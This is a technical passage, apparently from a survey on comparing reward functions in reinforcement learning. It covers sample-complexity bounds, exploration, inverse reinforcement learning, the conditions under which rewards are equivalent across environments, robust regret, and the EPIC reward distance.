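Azar and colleagues also claimed a matching lower bound, but Zurek and Chen report gaps in the proof in the 2013 journal version. One gap is that the proof assumed an estimate for one state-action pair need only use samples from that pair, but in the environments it constructed, samples from other pairs are also informative. Zurek and Chen's replacement covers methods that fix the number of samples per pair in advance. For methods that choose the number as they sample, they cite a 2020 bound by Feng and colleagues, which differs only in having a smaller logarithmic factor.

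### Two rewards from the same samples

Comparing two reward functions barely increases the number of samples needed, because the transitions don't depend on the reward, so the same estimated transition table works for both. To cover K reward functions fixed in advance, we divide the permitted chance of failure by K, and the bound depends only logarithmically on that chance. Even a million reward functions would only double Zurek and Chen's figure for the example.

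Regret depends on the exact optimal policy for R_B, but sampling only gives a nearly optimal one. Suppose a program makes a single choice between two actions. Under R_B, the first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the second gives the same reward with probability 0.5001. Under R_A, the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives nothing. The optimal policy for R_B takes the second action, so the regret is 1, the entire range of returns. If we swap the two probabilities, the regret is zero.

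Either action is within 0.0001 of optimal under R_B, so we can find a good policy for R_B without drawing any samples. Finding the regret requires learning which probability is larger, which takes tens of millions of samples, and this number grows without limit as the two probabilities get closer. It is more practical to report the worst loss under R_A among all policies that are nearly optimal under R_B. This measure is similar to the wider definition of regret that Skalse and colleagues use, and it doesn't jump when a transition probability changes slightly.

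### Exploring without a simulator

A robot in a building has to reach a state before it can sample it, because it can't be placed there on request. The standard illustration of how hard this can be is the combination lock, which might have, for example, a row of 30 positions with two actions at each. One action leads to the next position, the other ends the attempt, and only the final correct move gives a reward. A program that acts at random succeeds about once in 2³⁰ (1.07 billion) attempts. After a million attempts, it has about one chance in a thousand of having seen any reward, and until it sees one it has nothing to learn from.

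A program that records the results of its attempts opens the same lock in at most 31 attempts. It repeats the moves that worked, then tries an untested action at the first position where the correct one is unknown. If the attempt ends there, it records the other action as correct, so it fails at most once at each of the 30 positions. The program must be able to observe its position for this to work. If a half-correct code looked the same as a wrong one, the program would have to search all 2³⁰ codes, as in the tree with a single hidden reward.

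Directed exploration applies this idea to any environment with few states by making the program seek out states and actions it has rarely tried. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) cites a known result that, for one reward function given in advance, on the order of |S||A|H²/ε² attempts are needed, where H is the number of steps per attempt. For the 30-step lock and ε = 0.5, this is about 216,000. That is far more than 31 because the bound also covers environments with random outcomes. But doubling the length of the lock raises the bound only to about 1.7 million, while random search would then need around 10¹⁸ attempts.

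So exploration is not a fundamental obstacle in small environments, but it can still be one for the algorithms people run. Jin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that essentially all standard algorithms deployed in practice explored by simple randomisation or variants of it, and they expected such methods to need extremely many samples.

### Generalising across states

These bounds all grow with the number of states, so they are useless for an environment with 10³⁰ states. Practical systems generalise across large environments by describing each state and action with d features, such as distances and speeds, and predicting action values from those features. In the simplest version, the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. If the true optimal action values have exactly this form, only d weights are unknown, however many states there are, so one might expect a modest number of samples to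 be enough, as in ordinary linear regression.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that even when the optimal action values are linear in d known features and a simulator is available, any method that always finds a good action may need a number of queries exponential in either d or the horizon H. In regression, each example comes with its answer, but in reinforcement learning the optimal value of an action depends on acting optimally afterwards, which is what the program is trying to learn.

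The proof by Weisz and colleagues uses the fact that in d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. They give every state an action for each of these directions and choose one direction as the secret vector of weights. The matching action has a higher value than the others, which look almost identical. Trying one wrong action therefore reveals almost nothing about which action is right. At the last step, where rewards appear, even the right action is better by only an exponentially small amount, so random noise hides its advantage there too.

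The construction needs an enormous number of actions. With only two or three, a polynomial number of samples is enough, but then the computation becomes the obstacle. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, showed this by turning a logic puzzle into an environment. The puzzle is a formula made of clauses with three variables each, and at most one assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. The conversion works as follows:

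1. Each state is an assignment of true or false to the variables.
2. In each state, the environment presents a clause that the current assignment fails to satisfy, and the three actions each flip one of its variables.
3. The solution satisfies that clause, so it must differ from the current assignment in at least one of the three variables. At least one action therefore brings the program closer to the solution.
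4. Reaching the solution gives a large reward. Running out of steps gives a reward so rarely that a program with polynomial running time will almost certainly never see one.

A good policy finds the solution, so a fast learning algorithm would also solve these puzzles quickly. Kane and colleagues arranged the rewards so that the optimal values of both states and actions are weighted sums of known features. Few samples are enough to identify a good policy, but no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, can find it unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes/no questions that a randomised program can answer in polynomial time without ever giving a false "yes", and most computer scientists believe it is smaller than NP. A follow-up, *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023), shows that the running time must be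 exponential in the number of features and the number of steps, under a stronger assumption about how hard such puzzles are.

Exploring an environment can take provably more computation than the prediction problem associated with it. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) shows this for a class of block MDPs, in which the program sees a rich observation, such as an image, that comes from one of a small number of hidden states. Even an algorithm that was given the solutions to its prediction problems would have no efficient way to maximise reward. The difficulty is therefore not just that of prediction problems such as fitting a neural network, which are also hard in the worst case but which people solve every day. The proof relies on an assumption from cryptography, that it is hard to recover a secret string of bits from noisy sums of some of them.

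Efficient learning is possible under stronger assumptions. Here "efficient" means polynomial in the number of states, or in the number of features and steps. The table lists the main cases from these papers. Its last column matters for comparing rewards because an assumption that involves the reward may hold for R_A but fail for R_B.

| Assumption | Efficient in samples? | Efficient in computation? | Involves the reward? |
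|---|---|---|---|
| Few enough states to list | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transition probabilities linear in known features | Yes | Yes | No |
| Action values of every policy linear in known features, with a simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal action values linear, with no randomness in transitions or rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal state and action values linear, with two or three actions | Yes | No, unless NP = RP | Yes |
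| Only optimal action values linear, with very many actions | No | No | Yes |

The second row describes a linear MDP, in which each action's distribution over next states is a weighted combination of d unknown components, with the action's features as the weights. This restricts only the transition function, so features that work for the intended reward also work for a learned one.

Polynomial bounds can still be very large. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) gives the best known guarantee for linear MDPs, a total shortfall from optimal behaviour of order d√(H³K) over K attempts, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps per attempt. Guaranteeing an average shortfall per attempt below ε therefore takes about d²H³/ε² attempts. With 100 features, 100 steps and ε =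 1, this is again 10¹⁰.

Zhang and colleagues improve on this when the best action in every state beats the others by at least some margin Δ. The total shortfall then stays below roughly d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵, up to logarithmic factors, no matter how many attempts the program makes. In the same example, the second term alone is 10²². No attempt can lose more than 100, so the total shortfall could not exceed the bound in the first 10²⁰ attempts anyway. In Zhang and colleagues' numerical experiments, the shortfall grew roughly logarithmically, which is better evidence than the bound that the algorithm is practical.

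Large successes in practice are consistent with this, but they took a lot of computation. Kane and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a board-game program that trained on 5,000 specialised processors for 13 days, and OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2 that used 128,000 processor cores for 180 days. Neither result came with a proof that the policy was close to optimal.

### Exploring once for many rewards

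People who design rewards often adjust them repeatedly after seeing the resulting behaviour. Learning from scratch each time wastes the experience already collected. Jin and colleagues therefore split the work into two phases. In the exploration phase, the program acts in the environment without any reward and records the transitions. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a nearly optimal policy from the records alone. The same records must work for any number of reward functions, including ones that somebody picks after inspecting the data.

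Their algorithm creates its own temporary goals:

1. For each state and each time step, define a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise.
2. Run an existing learning algorithm on each of these rewards and keep the policies it produces.
3. Collect data by repeatedly choosing one of these policies at random and running it.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities from the data.
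5. For each reward function of interest, solve the estimated MDP.

Some states are almost impossible to reach, and the algorithm can safely ignore them. Jin and colleagues ignore a state at a given step if no policy reaches it then with probability greater than ε/(2|S|H²). Across |S| states and H steps, the chance of meeting any ignored state is at most ε/(2H). The total reward in an attempt is at most H, so ignoring these states reduces the expected total reward by at most ε/2.

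Exploration needs at least on the order of |S|²|A|H²/ε² attempts, which is |S| times as many as learning for one reward function known in advance. With a single known reward, the program only needs to estimate the average future value of the states that may follow each action. Someone who chooses the reward after seeing the data can place high rewards on exactly the states that the sample over-represents. To guard against this, the program has to estimate the whole distribution over next states, which takes about |S| times as many samples.

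For 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and ε = 1, learning with one known reward function takes about 10⁸ attempts, and reward-free exploration takes at least about 10¹¹. If we are comparing two reward functions and have both at the start, two separate runs need fewer attempts by these bounds. Reward-free exploration is worthwhile when there are more reward functions than states, or when we don't yet know which ones we will need to compare.

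The guarantee for the algorithm itself is much weaker. Its leading term is H⁵|S|²|A|/ε², but a second term, |S|⁴|A|H⁷/ε, is larger unless ε is below 1/(|S|²H²). In the example, the second term comes to 10²⁷ attempts. Later researchers looked for more direct ways to explore. The algorithm in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) skips the temporary goals and reduces the estimation error for every policy under every reward function at once. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the idea to linear MDPs, using the program's uncertainty as a temporary reward. In such a setting, the number of attempts can depend on the number of features, d, instead of the number of states, with a cited bound of order d³H⁶/ε².

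### One representation, many policies

Reward-free exploration shares the data, but the program still has to solve a planning problem for each reward. Successor features share some of that work too. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(s, a). For a policy π, let ψᵢ be the expected discounted total of feature i when the program follows π. Then the expected return is

J(π) = Σ wᵢψᵢ,

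and once we know the totals ψᵢ, we can evaluate π under any such reward with d multiplications.

The environment from the previous section has a poor and a rich state. With γ = 0.9, we use two features, which count steps spent staying in the poor state and steps spent in the rich state. Starting from the poor state, a policy that always stays has discounted totals of 10 and 0, and a policy that searches until it gets rich has 0 and 8.18. With rewards of 1 for staying and 3 for being rich, the returns are 10 and 24.55, so searching is better. If the reward for being rich is only 1, we can calculate the new returns from the same totals without running the environment again. They are 10 and 8.18, so staying is better.

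This example has only two policies worth considering, but an environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| policies that fix one action per state, so a program cannot store the totals for all of them. It can instead keep a small library of policies and choose, in each state, the action that looks best under the new reward according to any policy in the library. The result is at least as good as every policy in the library, but it may be far from optimal if earning the new reward requires behaviour that none of them shows.

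Forward-backward representations try to produce the optimal policy directly. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to s′, including the present one, after taking action a in s and then following a policy. If the reward depends only on the state, the action value is Σ M(s, a, s′)R(s′). The method learns two functions, F and B, that each return d numbers, and it learns them together with a family of policies π_z, one for each vector z. The training aims at two conditions:

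- For the policy π_z, M(s, a, s′) equals the dot product F(s, a, z) · B(s′).
- In each state, π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

Given a reward function R, we compute z_R = Σ B(s′)R(s′). The action values of the policy π_z with z = z_R are F(s, a, z_R) · z_R. By the second condition, this policy takes the action with the highest value in every state. A policy that is greedy with respect to its own action values is optimal, so a single sum over states gives an optimal policy for any reward.

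The first condition cannot hold exactly in a large environment. Averaging M over the actions of a fixed policy gives an invertible |S| × |S| matrix, and a product of two smaller tables can only reproduce it if d is at least |S|. When d is less than |S|, there are different reward functions R_A and R_B with the same vector z, so the method assigns them the same policy. An estimate of regret based on that policy would be zero, even if R_A and R_B have optimal policies with nothing in common. The method's policies are useful as candidates, and their returns are valid lower bounds on the optimum, but getting the same policy for two rewards doesn't show that the rewards agree.

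### The inner loop of inverse reinforcement learning

Learning a reward function from demonstrations may require a lot of exploration before there is anything to compare. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure as a game between a reward function and a policy. In the outer loop, the algorithm picks the reward function under which the expert most outperforms the current policy. In the inner loop, it trains a policy on that reward function, which means solving a full reinforcement learning problem each time. It repeats both loops until the expert no longer outperforms the policy by much under any reward function.

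In the worst case, learning a policy by sampling an unknown environment takes on the order of |A|^T interactions to get within half of the best possible return, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the length of a demonstration. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a tree in which the expert always turns left. The outer loop may produce a reward function that gives +1 at the expert's leaf and +1 at a random leaf the expert never visits. To optimise this reward, the program has to search the whole tree, although the second leaf has nothing to do with the task.

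Swamy and colleagues avoid the search by starting the learner in states from the expert's demonstrations. One of their two algorithms works backwards, first learning what to do at the last step, starting from states the expert reached there, then what to do one step earlier, and so on. With the combination lock, this is like starting with 29 digits already entered. Each of the T steps takes on the order of T³|A|²/ε² interactions, times a logarithmic factor. With 2 actions, 60 steps and ε = 0.1, the total is about 5 × 10⁹, compared with 10¹⁸ for blind search.

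Errors can build up with this approach, because the learner practises in states the expert reached and one early mistake can take it somewhere it has never practised. If the average training error per step is ε, the final policy can fall short of the expert by as much as εT² over T steps, while the standard approach has a bound of εT in terms of its own training error. With T = 100 and errors of 0.001, the bounds are 10 and 0.1. Swamy and colleagues therefore propose FILTER, which starts some attempts from expert states and others from the normal starting state.

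In four of the five test environments, which were simulated walking tasks and large mazes, FILTER found strong policies with far fewer interactions than a well-tuned version of the standard approach. Starting from expert states half the time worked best for walking, and always doing so worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) gets a similar speed-up on simulated robots without resetting the learner to expert states. It adds the expert's recorded transitions to the learner's training data instead.

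FILTER needs an environment that can start in an arbitrary state. Most simulators allow this, but Swamy and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it in the real world. A more important limit for comparing rewards is that regret depends on the optimal policy for the learned reward, which FILTER may not find. The shortcut works because the learner only has to match the expert under each reward, which is enough for imitation. Swamy and colleagues point out that the learner needn't find the optimal policy for any of these rewards.

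Suppose the learned reward in the tree is 1 at the expert's leaf and 2 at the spurious one. A learner that starts from the expert's states will probably reach the expert's leaf and do well on the real task. The optimal policy for the learned reward goes to the spurious leaf and earns nothing under the true reward. An experimenter who judged the learned reward by the trained policy would call it sound, but someone who later optimised that reward more thoroughly would get a policy that fails completely.

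## When the deployment environment cannot be sampled

All the methods in the previous section learn about an environment by acting in it or in a simulator of it. Sometimes neither is possible. A household robot may have to work in homes that nobody has built yet, and laboratory trials will not reveal their layout.

If we can sample an unknown environment, we can approximate the best return for each reward function more closely with more samples and computation. If we can't sample it, we have only a set of transition functions it might have. Each of these can have a different optimal policy and a different regret, so until we learn which one is correct, we can only list the possible regrets, even with unlimited computation.

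Many practical cases lie between full access to the deployment environment and none. A hospital, for example, has records of the treatments its doctors gave, but it can't experiment freely on patients. The records narrow down the possible effects of those treatments but provide little information about treatments the doctors didn't give.

### Agreement that ends when the environment changes

Gleave and colleagues give an example in which a program can reach three states, A, B and C. The user likes A best, then B, then C. The learned reward also ranks A first but ranks C above B. Suppose the user's reward for ending up in A, B or C is 10, 6 or 0, and the learned reward is 10, 2 or 5. In testing, the best policy under either reward goes to A, so the regret is zero.

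Now suppose that A cannot be reached in the deployment environment. A policy that optimises the learned reward goes to C and earns the user 0, when going to B would have earned 6. Since only B and C are left, this loss is the entire range of returns, so the regret as a fraction of the range rises from 0 to 1. The same would happen with any other numbers that give the same two rankings.

A different test would have exposed the problem, but better optimisation would not have. B and C both exist in the test environment, so an experimenter could compare a policy that ends in B with one that ends in C. The wider definition of regret from Skalse and colleagues includes this comparison. Moving from B to C increases the learned reward but lowers the user's reward by 6, which is 0.6 of the range in the test environment.

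On Gleave and colleagues' three-by-three grid, the Path and Cliff rewards have the same best policy when every move succeeds, but they give different penalties for an accident. If the program is likely enough to slip in the wrong direction, its best policy under Cliff is to move along the top row instead of the middle one. It then takes a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling off a cliff, which carries a penalty of 4.

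A simplified version of our own shows how likely a fall has to be for the two rewards to favor different routes. The top route always carries a penalty of 1 under both rewards. The middle route has no penalty except at one exposed step, where the program may fall. The penalty for falling is 1 under Path and 4 under Cliff.

| Chance of falling | Expected cost of middle route under Path | Expected cost of middle route under Cliff | Cost of top route |
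|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The middle route is optimal under both rewards as long as the chance of falling is below 0.25. At 0.5, someone who cares about Cliff but trains on Path has a regret of 1. A test grid with a 0.1 chance of falling would still produce the same policy for both rewards, so adding randomness to a test helps tell them apart only if there is enough of it.

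### Rewards that agree in one environment only

In both examples, the experimenter could have found the disagreement by comparing the rewards on suboptimal policies too. But two rewards can rank every policy in the same order in one environment and still lead to opposite behaviour in another.

The reason is the change mentioned earlier, which moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the random next state. Two reward functions differ by S′-redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

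E[R_A(s, a, S′)] = E[R_B(s, a, S′)],

where E is the average over next states under the environment's transition function. The definition also allows any change at all to the reward for a transition that never happens in that environment.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards have the same policy ordering in an environment exactly when some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. In symbols, there must be a positive number λ and a potential Φ such that, for every s and a,

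E[R_B(s, a, S′)] = λE[R_A(s, a, S′)] + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s).

These equations are linear in λ and Φ, so in a known environment with few enough states to list, we can check whether two rewards rank all policies alike without computing any optimal policies. Skalse and Abate also give a condition for two rewards merely to have the same optimal policies, but it refers to the set of optimal actions under R_A, so we have to solve the MDP first.

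Shaping and scaling work in every environment with the same discount factor, but S′-redistribution depends on the transition function. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid that wraps around at the edges. In the slippery version, the action "right" moves the program straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other three directions work the same way. In the dry version, every move goes straight. The following numbers are our own but fit their description.

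| Where the program lands | R_A | R_B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, trying to move right earns an average of 1 under R_A and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under R_B. Trying to move left earns −1 under both, and moving up or down earns 0. The two rewards are therefore equivalent on this grid, and no experiment that measures only average returns there can distinguish them. On the dry grid, however, R_A rewards moving right and R_B rewards moving left.

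### How much a small change can matter

When two environments have different transition functions, however similar, we can group together all the rewards that are equivalent in the first environment. Skalse and Abate prove that every such group contains two rewards whose distance in the second environment is arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Suppose option 1 is better than option 2 by 1 under the intended reward. Option 2 leads to either of two equally good states with probability 0.5 each. The learned reward adds 100 if option 2 leads to the first state and subtracts 100 if it leads to the second. These changes cancel on average. If the probabilities in deployment are 0.51 and 0.49, the changes average 51 − 49 = 2, and option 2 looks better under the learned reward.

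The learned reward needs swings of 100 to overturn a difference of 1, so the theorem describes a worst case that may be rare. Learned rewards with a moderate range can't fail this badly after such a small change. But an experimenter would see no sign of the swings in the test environment, because they don't affect average returns there.

It also matters whether people deploy the policy they tested or optimise the learned reward again in the new environment. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, prove a bound that covers the tested policy. If a policy is optimal in a slightly wrong simulator, its loss in the real environment is at most

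2γR_max e/(1 − γ)².

Here R_max is the largest absolute value of the reward. The error e is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of the next states, for the state and action where this sum is largest. The bound assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action.

If R_A and R_B are equivalent in the simulator, a policy trained there on R_B is also optimal for R_A, so the bound limits the policy's loss under R_A however extreme R_B is. In the example with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, e is 0.02. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 3.6, while returns can range from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 396, which guarantees nothing because returns can differ by at most 200. The bound no longer applies if the program is retrained on R_B in the new environment, because it will then seek out the swings.

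One possible remedy is to allow only rewards that ignore the next state. Skalse and Abate point out that no two such rewards differ by S′-redistribution alone. But they can still differ by S′-redistribution combined with potential shaping. Suppose a shortcut leads into mud half the time, and no other action leads there. The learned reward equals the true reward plus 4.5 for taking the shortcut and minus 10 for the next action if the program is in the mud. With γ = 0.9, the average effect of these changes is 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 0 each time the program takes the shortcut. If the shortcut leads into the mud nine times out of ten in deployment, the average effect is 4.5 − 8.1 = −3.6. If it never does, the effect is 4.5.

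Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. Skalse and Abate consider a program that can go to its destination directly or through an intermediate stop. Suppose we add 90 to the reward for the first leg of the longer route and subtract 100 from the second. With γ = 0.9 this is potential shaping, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With γ = 0.95 the longer route loses 5, which may change the best choice.

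These results also limit what anyone can learn from demonstrations. A person's optimal behaviour on the slippery grid fits R_A and R_B equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. The same is true of a person who makes occasional mistakes, provided the chance of each mistake depends only on how much return it would lose. Skalse and Abate cite Cao and colleagues (2021), who showed that demonstrations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Here, seeing the same person once on the dry grid would be enough to distinguish R_A from R_B. But this approach only works if the demonstration environments differ in the ways that matter for deployment.

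### Agreement in every environment

If two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, we don't need to know which environment the program will face. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling meet this condition. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping is the only addition to the reward that preserves optimal policies for every reward function and every transition function, but this leaves open whether two particular rewards can lead to the same behaviour everywhere if they differ in some other way.

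Skalse and Abate give an example of two reward functions that do. R_A assigns a reward of 1 if action a in state s leads to state s₁ and ε if it leads to s₂, where ε is between 0 and 1. R_B swaps these two rewards. Both assign 0 to every other transition.

To check this, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the action leads to s₁ and s₂. Let N(π) be the expected number of times policy π takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Then

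J_A(π) = (p₁ + εp₂)N(π) and J_B(π) = (εp₁ + p₂)N(π).

The transition function fixes both factors in brackets. If p₁ or p₂ is positive, both factors are positive, and both rewards rank policies by N(π). If p₁ and p₂ are both zero, every policy has zero return under both rewards. The two rewards therefore order policies the same way in every environment. Skalse and Abate use ε = 0.5, but any positive ε works. The example fails with ε = 0, because if the action always leads to s₁, R_B gives no reward while R_A still rewards the action.

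Shaping and scaling cannot turn R_A into R_B if there is a second action. Both rewards are zero when the second action leaves the program in the same state, so any potential must satisfy γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = 0 in every state, and Φ is therefore zero everywhere. Only scaling remains, and multiplying R_A by λ gives R_B only if λ = ε and λε = 1, which is impossible when ε is less than 1.

The example works because the program chooses whether to take the action but cannot influence where it leads. This requires the state to contain everything that affects the outcome. Suppose the action is walking down an icy path, and the program can put salt on the path beforehand, which makes s₁ more likely. If the state doesn't record the salt, R_A favours salting and R_B opposes it. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards can differ only by shaping and scaling if they must agree on every comparison between probability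 distributions over sequences of moves, including distributions that no policy could produce in an ordinary MDP.

Nobody has yet found a complete condition for two rewards to have the same policy ordering under all transition functions, or for them to share optimal policies under all transition functions.

Two reward functions that are never positive can have different optimal policies even if they are zero for exactly the same transitions. Matching zeros may seem sufficient because both functions penalize the same transitions, but the sizes of the penalties matter when every action has one. Suppose there is one state with two actions, whose rewards are −1 and −2 under R_A and −2 and −1 under R_B. Neither function is ever zero, so their zeros match, but the first action is best under R_A and the second is best under R_B.

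The rule does hold if every state has at least one action that never incurs a penalty, whichever state it leads to. The best possible return is then zero in every environment, so the optimal policies under both rewards are those that never incur a penalty, regardless of how large the penalties are.

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies in every environment and still rank other policies differently. Suppose a program can wait without penalty or take one of two actions, each penalized only if it leads to a pit. The penalties for the first and second actions are 1 and 2 under R_A, and 2 and 1 under R_B. Both rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment. But if both actions always lead to the pit, the second action is worse under R_A and the first is worse under R_B.

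We also don't know how hard it is to decide whether two given rewards, written out as tables, share optimal policies under every transition function. The relevant complexity class is co-NP, which contains the questions where every "no" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Here, a proof of "no" is one transition function under which the optimal policies differ. A program can check it by solving the resulting MDP for each reward with linear programming and comparing the optimal actions.

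This places the question in co-NP, provided that whenever such a transition function exists, there is one with probabilities short enough to write down. It is an open question whether the problem is also co-NP-hard. If so, it most likely has no polynomial-time solution.

### Why a large distance doesn't guarantee a large regret

Since the deployment environment is unavailable, a number computed from the two rewards alone would be useful if it limited the regret in every environment. The distance that Gleave and colleagues propose provides an upper limit of this kind, but they argue that no reward distance can give a lower limit in arbitrary environments. In their example, the environment moves to a random state whatever the program does. All policies then have the same expected return, so the regret is zero however different the rewards are.

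The argument holds only if the reward does not depend directly on the action, a condition it leaves unstated. In our first example, with one state and three options, the program's choices never affected the state either, but the regret was 2. If R_A gives 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right, and R_B does the reverse, optimising the wrong reward loses the full range of returns in every environment.

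The conclusion still holds in a slightly narrower form. If two rewards depend only on the states, like the user's reward and the learned reward in the example with A, B and C, their regret is zero in the random environment. A distance that gives them any value above zero therefore can't be a lower bound on regret, even after multiplying it by a small constant. A distance that gave such pairs a value of zero would miss the disagreements it was supposed to detect.

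A small distance can therefore guarantee low regret in an unseen environment, but a large distance only suggests that regret may be high. For a single known environment, Skalse and Abate prove a lower bound on regret using the STARC distances, which depend on the transition function. The random environment is not a counterexample to this bound, because all policies do equally well there under either reward, so the STARC distance between the rewards is zero.

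### One policy for many possible environments

When we can describe the set of possible environments, we can look for a policy that does reasonably well in all of them. Not knowing which environment we will face is then part of a well-defined problem, and we can ask how much computation is needed to solve it.

Petrik and colleagues start with an estimated transition function and a limit on its error for each state and action. They treat any transition function within these limits as possible. They also assume the errors are independent, so the worst case for one state and action doesn't restrict the others.

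Under these assumptions, finding the policy with the highest worst-case return takes polynomial time. We can work backwards as in value iteration, using the worst possible next-state probabilities at each step. For example, suppose an action leads to states worth 10 and 0 with an estimated probability of 0.5 each, and the absolute errors in these two probabilities total at most 0.2. In the worst case, the good state has a probability of 0.4, so the expected value is 4 instead of 5. We make this adjustment separately for every state and action.

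Regret makes the problem much harder. Petrik and colleagues measure a new policy against a baseline, such as the treatment rule that a hospital already uses. They look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement,

max_π min_τ [J(π, τ) − J(π_B, τ)],

where π_B is the baseline and τ ranges over the possible transition functions. They prove that this is NP-hard even though the errors are independent and each environment is written out as a table. Even finding the worst environment for one given policy is NP-hard. The same transition can affect both returns, so a change that hurts the new policy may hurt the baseline just as much. Its effect on the difference depends on what happens in other states, and the program can no longer treat each state separately.

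To apply this to comparing rewards, suppose the baseline policy was trained on the intended reward and the other policy on the learned reward. With both policies fixed, finding the possible environment where the second falls furthest behind the first under the intended reward is the NP-hard problem just described. The theorem doesn't cover the regret between optimal policies, which would both change with the environment.

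The best policy against several environments may also have to be randomized. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two possible environments and two new actions.

| Policy | Return in environment 1 | Return in environment 2 | Guaranteed gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between actions 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

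Each action improves on the baseline in one environment and matches it in the other. Choosing between them by tossing a coin gains 0.5 on average in both. A single known MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so solving the two environments separately and choosing one of the solutions would miss the best policy here.

A more cautious test accepts a new policy only if its worst return is at least as good as the baseline's best return. Even the baseline fails this test, since its worst return is 1 and its best is 2. The test can compare the two policies in different environments, although in reality both would face the same one.

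The problem becomes tractable again if we know exactly how the environment responds to the baseline's actions. The baseline's return is then a fixed number, so maximising the guaranteed improvement is the same as maximising the worst-case return. Petrik and colleagues use this in a practical approximation that treats the baseline's transitions as known, which is reasonable when most of the data come from running the baseline.

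All of this assumes that we can specify which environments are possible. Petrik and colleagues derive their error limits from samples or domain knowledge, and only domain knowledge is available for an environment that nobody has tried. In the example with A, B and C, the worst-case regret is zero if we assume that A will always be reachable, and the full range of returns if it may not be. We can calculate both figures, but calculating them doesn't settle which assumption to make.

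## Reward distances that avoid computing optimal policies

EPIC, DARD and STARC measure the difference between two reward functions without computing an optimal policy for either. All three use the rewards themselves, and DARD and STARC also use some knowledge of the transition function. But a distance is only useful if we know what it implies about behaviour, and using one to bound regret requires some of the information left out when computing it.

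### EPIC: averaging out the shaping

Gleave and colleagues named their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It removes any potential shaping from each reward function, then measures how strongly the two results correlate.

We can't simply subtract the potential, because a learned reward comes as a single table or network with any shaping mixed in. However, shaping leaves a trace in the averages. If someone shapes a reward with a potential Φ, every move out of state s loses Φ(s), so the average reward for leaving s falls by the same amount. EPIC uses these averages to cancel the shaping:

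C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The lower-case letters denote the transition whose reward we are adjusting. The capital letters are random variables. We draw the states S and S′ independently from some distribution over states, and the action A from some distribution over actions. The three terms in the brackets average the reward over moves out of s′, moves out of s, and all moves.

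Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. Raising Φ(s′) by 1 raises the reward by γ and lowers the first average term by γ, so these changes also cancel. The last term removes what is left of the average potential.

For example, suppose a program is in one of two rooms and can stay or cross to the other at every step, with γ = 0.9. R_A gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in room 2. R_B adds potential shaping to R_A, with a potential of 0 for room 1 and 10 for room 2. R_C gives a reward of 1 for every crossing. We draw rooms and actions uniformly.

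| Move | R_A | R_B | R_C | C(R_A) | C(R_B) | C(R_C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 to room 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Room 1 to room 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Room 2 to room 1 | 0 | −10 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Room 2 to room 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

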